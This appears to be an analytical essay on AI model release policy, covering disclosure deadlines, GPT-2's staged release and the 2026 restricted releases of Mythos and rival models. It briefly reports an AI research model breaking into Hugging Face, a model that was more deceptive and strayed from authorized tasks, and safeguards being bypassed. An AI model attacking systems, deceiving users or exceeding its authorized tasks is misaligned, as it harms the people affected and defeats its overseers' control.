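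A flaw is more likely to stay secret until the deadline if the deadline is shorter. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate and a flaw has a 50% chance of staying secret for 90 days, it has a 79% chance of staying secret for 30. But a shorter deadline only helps users if the vendor can finish the repair in that time.

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix the flaws that could do the most damage. Project Zero sets the same deadline for everything it reports, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's approach seems better for vendors that can't fix everything at once, since the shorter deadlines show which flaws to fix first. Project Zero's approach is simpler and leaves less to argue about, but Project Zero also reports only fairly serious flaws, so it has less need to distinguish between them.

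Anthropic also revealed that it was still holding serious reports past its existing 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Waiting may have been kind to the maintainers, but vendors will take a 30-day deadline less seriously if the company has not enforced a longer one.

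Project Zero and Anthropic have therefore kept coordinated disclosure but shortened its timeline, while the Linux kernel has dropped embargoes for flaws found by AI. PHP's developers still used an embargo in October.

### The trouble for small projects

The kernel's rule suits a project with many maintainers. Kroah-Hartman said the kernel's normal public process for handling bugs worked very well, especially when a report came with a fix. A library that one volunteer maintains in their spare time may have no such process. If researchers publish a flaw in it before the volunteer has read the report, attackers may be the only people who notice it.

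PHP is far better supported than most open-source projects, but its patches still came 71 days after Calif's report. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 10. The developers needed a fix that wouldn't break the many extensions other people had written for PHP. The PHP Foundation paid several people to work on it, eventually through weekends and around the clock, and said this would have been impossible without its funding.

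Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that companies might fix flaws with deadlines before more serious flaws without them, and that some might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero shortened its deadline gradually, partly for these reasons. A gradual schedule gives large companies time to hire people and automate their testing, but it does less for a volunteer who can do neither.

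Secrecy has disadvantages for small projects too, because it limits who can help with a repair. The Linux kernel's documentation warns that a few people working in private are less likely to produce the best fix. Publishing a description of the flaw without the reproducer might attract help while giving attackers somewhat less to work with. But someone with the right skills has to notice it, which is more likely for Linux than for an obscure library.

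Anthropic will negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a technical standard. It says it will include a patch with its reports where possible and agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new deadlines won't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

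A ready-made patch saves maintainers some work, but they still have to check that the flaw is real and that the patch doesn't break anything. Between July and October, PHP's security team handled more than 100 reports that turned out to be duplicates, mistaken or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

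## Did other laboratories follow OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2?

Several rivals matched the pace of OpenAI's staged release for about six months, until two students published a full-sized copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had begun releasing the language model in 2019, from the weakest version to the strongest, and watched for misuse between steps. It was trying to give people time to prepare for a model that could write convincing fake news, because there was no vendor to warn, as there is when someone finds a software flaw.

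### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a sentence or two, it could add several paragraphs of plausible news, though this often took a few tries. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. Models with more parameters usually perform better.

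| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, so some accounts mention 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its February announcement, *Better Language Models*, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It feared that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam, and it also withheld the training data and code. OpenAI did not describe the plan as a staged release until May. Before then, rivals couldn't tell whether it would ever release the full model.

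OpenAI's staff were not sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they also wanted to set a precedent. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community from between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the staged release was partly symbolic. If laboratories didn't start changing their publication habits while it still seemed like a joke, this person said, "we're not going to be ready to change them in five years".

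OpenAI also wanted to shape the discussion before anyone else released similar work. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of their new method, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such work in the normal way. Neither Google nor anyone else had promised OpenAI to hold back in return.

### Rivals that kept pace

Before building Grover, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked to study GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, the team's lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version and didn't let the team change how the model chose words. So the team built its own model between April and late May 2019. Grover specialized in fake news, writing articles to match a headline and web address that the user supplied. Test readers trusted its propaganda more than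 propaganda written by people.

Zellers's team withheld the largest Grover model from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names. The team also published the training code and detectors that could recognize Grover's writing. Crootof attributes the decision to withhold the model partly to OpenAI's argument, but Zellers did not accept that argument. He thought "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders needed models to study. He withheld the model mainly because publishing everything at once might "rub people the wrong way".

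AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also complied, although its researchers thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress text generators. They published only a 345-million-parameter version of their model, and pointed out that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. They said they respected colleagues who had thought hard about the issue, and were "following their lead regarding release policy for now".

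Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, promised in May not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that releasing a bigger model first would have been unfair. The company also assumed that OpenAI would publish the full model soon, so it must have expected to lose little by waiting.

In August the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. It published the code but not the model. The senior member of OpenAI attributed this to fear of bad publicity. But NVIDIA also had more to gain from publishing the code, which made it easier for others to train large models on its chips.

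The size of the largest public version of GPT-2 gave these groups a limit that was easy to follow and easy for others to check. But size was a crude measure of danger. A version of Grover wrote better fake news than a GPT-2 of the same size because its makers had trained it for that purpose.

### A student changes his mind

On June 6, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish his copy unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent hundreds of hours on it, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him. Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its warnings had made the project more attractive to him. He told Shevlane that "it was much cooler to do something scary."

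Leahy emailed OpenAI when he made the announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy. Clark described in detail how propagandists might use the model. This made Leahy more worried, but he still meant to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for laboratories to get used to releasing models cautiously before they built dangerous ones. Leahy agreed completely, and on June 13 he announced that he would not release the model.

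Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) reports that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better and GPT-2 scored 18.67. It did much worse still on two other tests. Leahy thought it was less dangerous for generating text than even the small version OpenAI had published in February, though someone might be able to use it as a shortcut to a better model.

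Withholding such a weak model probably protected nobody, but Leahy's decision is good evidence that the precedent mattered to people outside OpenAI, because the argument about precedent persuaded him when the argument about GPT-2's dangers had not.

### The full-sized copy

On August 20, OpenAI released the half-sized version of GPT-2 and said that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full version. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of that size.

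In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience of language modeling had copied it, they said, so a great many other people could too. They reasoned that releasing their copy would add little to the danger because it was "not unique". They also cited the Grover team's finding that large language models are useful for detecting text written by such models. Gokaslan and Cohen's group had built its copy by adapting Grover's published training code, so the Grover team had helped to undermine the restraint it was practicing.

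The team estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of computing, which Google again provided for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. He and Cohen had written to GPT-2's developers with technical questions but received no answer. They never told OpenAI's policy team that they planned to release the model, so Clark had no chance to make his case to them, and nobody gave them the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

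In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could specify the style of its output, such as that of an online forum for conspiracy theories. This removed one of the main reasons people had given for thinking GPT-2 ill-suited to misuse, that it was hard to control. The Salesforce researchers argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums were an inadequate way to govern AI. They said they had consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and other nonprofits. A staff member there told Shevlane that the organization had supplied a list of questions to consider but had not recommended releasing the model.

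The Grover team then published its largest model, noting that several other large models were already public. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on November 5. It said it was completing its original plan to give other developers an example of a full staged release, but a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

Each laboratory's decision depended on what the others had released. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs treated the largest public version as their limit while no full-sized model had been published. After one was published, the Grover team saw little harm in publishing too. Organizations behave this way in an assurance game, where each holds back only as long as the others do. Restraint was unlikely to last because a single release could end it, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

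Google's cloud computing business made it harder for OpenAI to coordinate the groups that could build a model like GPT-2, because it increased their number. It gave free computing to Leahy and the Brown students, and it also helped the Grover and Salesforce teams. Gokaslan thought Google wanted papers based on its own chips because anyone who built on that work commercially would have to rent them. After Leahy attracted attention, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

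### Why some researchers resented OpenAI's approach

Companies found it easier to hold back than universities did. They can review papers before publication, and they employ lawyers and publicists who worry about scandal. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion. Google's researchers wrote that they were still weighing the risks and benefits. Shevlane could not get interviews with the developers, and he had only the word of OpenAI's senior member about Microsoft's motive, who had some interest in crediting OpenAI's influence.

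University researchers had more reason to object. OpenAI shared the larger versions with only four outside research groups, and journalists got to try GPT-2 before most scientists did. Many researchers thought it was their job to find out what a model could do and how it might go wrong, but the staged release made most of them wait along with everybody else.

They also suspected OpenAI of seeking credit. GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, so it was hard to say at what point such models had become dangerous. A laboratory that calls its model uniquely dangerous also implies that it is uniquely good. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

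Others objected on principle, including some of Shevlane's interviewees, who believed that scientific knowledge is almost always good for society or that governments rather than scientists should deal with misuse. Shevlane replies that a trained model is a tool as well as a piece of knowledge, and that a laboratory that posts the model online gives up its chance to influence how people use it. That seems right, although losing this influence matters much less if a student can make an equivalent tool in a few months.

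### Did the delay do any good?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because a malicious user had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI concluded in August that "Coordination is difficult, but possible." It was difficult partly because laboratories had to talk candidly about unreleased systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact.

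In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of either. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full version scored 6.91 and the half-sized one 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full version would add little risk.

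The lack of misuse might mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely, because the Brown copy had been public for over two months by then. But that is a short time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's results partly support him. Its best detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone, and detectors were more accurate when trained on text from larger models.

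Researchers could get text generated by GPT-2 without having the model, because OpenAI had published samples from its larger versions in May. Zellers's Grover team wanted more than samples because a real propagandist could change how the model selected words to make its output harder to detect. Giving many more researchers access under a legal agreement would have met most of this need, though it would also have increased the risk of a leak. Wider access might also have prolonged the restraint, since the Grover and Brown teams had both originally wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models when they couldn't get the access they needed.

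Critics also accused OpenAI, which was raising money from investors that year, of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Some publicity was unavoidable, because a laboratory can't set a precedent by delaying a model in secret, but the publicity also attracted Leahy.

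### The Partnership on AI's advice

After the GPT-2 release, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI brought researchers and managers together to discuss publication. They could not agree whether companies should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them. The Partnership on AI later issued six recommendations for researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals. It also warned that a competitor might use a laboratory's delay to launch its own system before anyone had prepared for the risks.

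The Partnership could not make anyone follow its advice. AI conferences had more power because researchers need to publish at them. Some conferences began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. Shevlane found that ethics reviewers mostly asked for changes to a paper's wording. Organizers considered rejection too harsh except in extreme cases, and the reviews had little effect on whether authors released their models.

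### Paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It published a paper in May 2020 and announced a commercial service in June that gave customers access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get its output back, but never receive a copy of the model.

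OpenAI's own staff first used the API as a tool to experiment with. They soon realized they might be able to sell access to it, and Microsoft's $1 billion investment the year before gave them a reason to try. A member of the policy team also saw it as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

Offering GPT-3 through an API solved several of the problems OpenAI had faced in 2019. The company could monitor how people used GPT-3, vet products built on it, cut off anyone who broke the rules, and withdraw the model at any time. Academics could study how GPT-3 behaved without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, though they could not inspect its weights.

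Rivals copied this arrangement. AI21 Labs, which had given away a small model in 2019, began selling access to a large one, and so did Cohere, a Canadian company. Both had rules on use much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where the company's name linked to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake. In 2026, several companies restricted access to new models within days of one another.

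GPT-3 was also much harder to copy, and the cost of computing delayed copies of it for far longer than appeals to other researchers had delayed copies of GPT-2. Leahy tried again, this time as a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteer researchers. He had come to believe that people needed an open version to study so that they could learn to control more dangerous models later. Google could not provide enough computing power. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then offered its chips in return for help testing them, but a global chip shortage held up its orders. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3 had.

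That protection weakens as training gets cheaper. Willison (2024) wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, and that much larger open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were available. The Brown students had published their own version of the training data that OpenAI withheld, and people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

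Restricted access spread, but there is little sign that publishing weights (the trained parameters) in stages became a regular practice outside OpenAI. OpenAI did it again in 2021 with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. During the pauses between stages, it learned that people were using CLIP to steer image-generating models, which it hadn't expected.

Money largely explains the difference. A laboratory that publishes its weights in stages puts up with months of criticism and then gives the model away, and the delay achieves little unless every capable rival waits too. Selling access earns money whether or not rivals hold back. The member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that even if someone publishes a similar model, a laboratory selling access can compete on speed, reliability and newer versions. But the same person worried that an open model would undercut OpenAI's rules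 against misuse, since people who wanted to break them could switch to it. Selling access can therefore remain profitable long after it has stopped preventing much harm.

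## Why did restricted release of AI models spread within days in 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. OpenAI introduced a restricted model for security specialists a week later, and one for biologists two days after that. Both companies could charge approved customers for a model while withholding it from everyone else, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

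### Three announcements in nine days

Mythos was better than its predecessors at writing code and working through long problems. This also made it better at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack, though Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

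Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and invited other AI developers to help set standards for the industry. It also published hashes of the details of many unfixed flaws, as proof that it had already found them.

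OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, on April 14, at first only to a limited number of vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze a program without its source code. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research, on April 16. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only businesses in the United States could apply at first, and they had to show that they did legitimate research, had controls against misuse and would let only approved staff use the model.

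Anthropic kept its best model from the public, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.4 to anyone and restricted a more permissive version of it. OpenAI also said it would rather rely on identity checks and clear criteria than "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It didn't name Anthropic, but this sounds like criticism of Anthropic's handpicked list.

### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

OpenAI's plans predated Anthropic's announcement, although the announcements looked like a trend to outsiders. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) noted that TIME published an article on April 24 about companies increasingly restricting their most capable models.

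On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced a pilot program for security work, including an invitation-only part for researchers who needed more capable or permissive models. On April 9, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalizing a security product for a small set of partners. Axios first said that OpenAI would limit its next general model to such a group, which would have been much closer to copying Anthropic, but corrected the story because the product was separate from that model.

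OpenAI must also have been developing GPT-Rosalind for some time. It had tested the model with a gene therapy company on unpublished RNA sequences and was working with customers such as Amgen and Moderna, which it could hardly have arranged in nine days.

Anthropic may still have affected when OpenAI announced its restricted release. Anthropic had accidentally leaked the existence of Mythos about two weeks before announcing it, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, so OpenAI had some warning. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) presented OpenAI's announcement as a response to Anthropic's. Anthropic's publicity could explain why OpenAI would announce early, but not a pilot that began in February. The two companies most likely arrived at similar policies separately, because their models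 were becoming dangerous in the same way at about the same time.

### What the head start achieved

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

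Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and according to its figures, few of the flaws it found had been patched.

| Open-source flaws by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | about 530 |
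| Patched | 75 |

(The reports include some that experts had not checked, because certain maintainers preferred to get them right away.)

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or only about 2% of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to prove both real and serious. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were faster, using a publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But the backlog lasted, and in November Anthropic was still holding serious reports past its 90-day deadline.

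Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the April announcement gave no error rates. The complaint was fair, because a tool that reports thousands of flaws may waste more of a maintainer's time than it saves if most of them are false alarms. In May, Anthropic partly addressed this by reporting that 90.6% of the checked flaws were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. But the company gave no such figures for the 10,000 flaws its partners were counting, saying only that one partner, Cloudflare, considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic also didn't say how many flaws Mythos had missed in the same code.

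Restricted access to Mythos also leaked. Two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum had used it regularly since the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly didn't use the model for security work, so any harm was probably slight, but that was because of its members' aims, not Anthropic's restrictions.

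### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos', but it took less than one month. On April 30, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference means little. A later version of Mythos succeeded six times to GPT-5.5's three and became the first model to complete a second simulated attack, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

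Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model, though the public version had strict safeguards. Axios reported on May 7 that OpenAI gave a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). So within a month, Mythos's developer was withholding its model while its main rival considered a comparable one safe enough to sell with safeguards.

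On May 22, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released one, Fable 5, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic offered the same model with fewer safeguards to vetted users as Mythos 5. It may simply have finished the safeguards it had been working on, since it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them, but it was also losing its reason to wait.

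| 2026 | For approved users only | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| April, Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Older, weaker models |
| April, OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.4 |
| May, OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.5 with safeguards |
| June, Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with safeguards |
| September, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | The rest of GPT-6 Astra |

The arrangement that lasted was closer to OpenAI's, although Anthropic got the attention for moving first. By June, both companies were selling a version of their best model with safeguards to the public and a more permissive version to people they had vetted.

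Google was a Glasswing partner and restricted its own Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. It is unclear whether Meta or xAI adopted anything comparable. Meta promoted open weights in the past partly because it gains when many businesses build on its models, so it would lose more by restricting access than a company that mainly sells access would.

Open-weight models matter most to attackers, who can run them without anyone watching and strip out safeguards. When Mythos appeared, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that such models would need "something like six months" to catch up at finding flaws. AISI made a similar estimate in July, putting the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025.

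The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights 11 days later. US government tests by NIST found it ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's answers. If so, Anthropic's decision to sell Fable helped a holdout catch up. But Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot's announcement, so Moonshot would have had to copy it quickly.

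In October Moonshot also showed some restraint, removing cyberattack material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the weights in November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Further training may restore the lost skill, as it can in protein models. But a company that publishes weights can't choose who uses them, so weakening the model for everyone was one of the few precautions Moonshot could take.

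### Whom does withholding delay?

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some security experts and open-source developers thought Anthropic should have released Mythos so that every defender could use it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) built a mathematical model that helps show when they would be right.

This model of the release decision has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal a restricted AI model, copy it or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organizations, often with little money. The laboratory can keep control of its AI model, publish the weights with safeguards, publish them with almost none, or give selected defenders access before publishing them.

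In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute while the laboratory keeps control, and each finds one at a constant rate. In the main example, adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights at the start would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. If the AI model is equally useful to both, withholding it holds back defenders more whenever sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster.

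This does not yet justify publishing, because an adversary might gain much more from the model than a defender, which can reverse the result. Opportunistic attackers may have no substitute for the model, so publishing it would give them almost all of its benefit, and nobody can recall published weights.

Commey also calculates the chance that a head start works, meaning that a selected defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public. It is

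*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)),

where *m* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *s* is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. Suppose Stamos was right and a comparable open-weight model ends the head start after six months. With Commey's value of 0.95 for *s*, the result depends heavily on the defenders.

| Average time to put protection in place | Chance that the head start works |
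|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 96% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's value) | 60% |
| 1 year | 32% |

For open-source software, one of the lower rows probably fits Glasswing better than the top one. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, which would put Glasswing in the top row. But that average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. It also leaves out the time a flaw waits for someone to check and report it, and the time users take to install the patch.

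Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions one considers reasonable. Keeping control came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey allowed a wider range of values, and in 7.7% with a narrower range. None of the values come from measurements, so the results are not a recommendation to publish.

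The model fits the events of 2026 only loosely. It treats all hosted access as one policy, so it can't compare Mythos, which about 50 organizations could use, with Fable, which Anthropic sold to the public. Most of the choices American companies faced fell between those two. The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a new open-weight model from China becomes available to both on the same day.

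One incident does support the worry that restrictions on AI models hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. OpenAI later found that the main attacker was one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so keeping that model unreleased had not prevented the attack.

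### Why the practice caught on

The danger was much easier to see than with GPT-2. Maintainers could confirm the flaws Mythos found in their own software, and a government institute tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI could see the same abilities developing in its own models, so it didn't need to trust Anthropic's warning. Visible danger explains why both companies acted in the same season, but not why they chose to vet customers instead of delaying their models for everyone.

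Money better explains why restricted release spread so quickly. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (roughly, words) they sent to Mythos and $125 for every million it wrote. OpenAI began charging published prices for GPT-Rosalind in October, after opening it to eligible organizations worldwide. Security companies and drug makers are good customers, and the public could still buy the versions with safeguards. A laboratory that loses so little money by holding back doesn't need to know what its rivals will do, and neither company waited for a promise from the other.

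More expensive forms of restraint, such as delaying a release or pausing training, did not spread so easily. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed the release to do more testing (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It had also stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and held back certain larger training runs until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could be expensive.

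OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The story also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Restricting access would have been a poor remedy, because vetting users doesn't stop a model from deceiving them. OpenAI had to give up the sales instead, at least until a later version came out in November.

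Government pressure came too late to explain why restricted release spread in April. Anthropic had briefed American officials on Mythos before the launch, but nothing suggests they asked for restrictions. By the end of the month, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access, partly for security reasons and partly because it doubted Anthropic had enough computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic had nevertheless opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations by early June.

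On June 12 the government went much further, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order came after Amazon researchers showed that they could get information about carrying out a cyberattack from Fable despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws Fable had found. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and OpenAI had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

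After that, any company releasing a powerful model had to consider that the government might shut the model down. This threat probably helped keep restrictions in place, but the order didn't reward companies for restricting access, since it took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders along with everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than 100 security and technology executives protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

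Some analysts thought the real motive was publicity, as critics had said of GPT-2. The security company AISLE found that small, free models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But AISLE had shown those models the faulty sections of code, while Mythos had to search whole programs. AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos could do things no earlier model had done. Anthropic surely welcomed the attention, but it may still have been right about the danger.

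Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve the public, a theory mtslive mentions in *The Day After Mythos*. The company denied it in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying that "compute is not a constraint". If the suspicion was right, Anthropic gave up even less by withholding Mythos than it seemed to. Neither publicity nor a shortage of computers at Anthropic explains why OpenAI had started vetting security researchers in February.

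Another objection applies even if the companies were sincere. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that everyone had to trust the decisions of a few private companies that don't answer to the public. OpenAI's identity checks partly address this, because defenders can apply without being on a list of chosen partners. In October Anthropic also opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. But each company still writes its own criteria and decides who meets them.

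## How can restraint be told apart from commercial secrecy?

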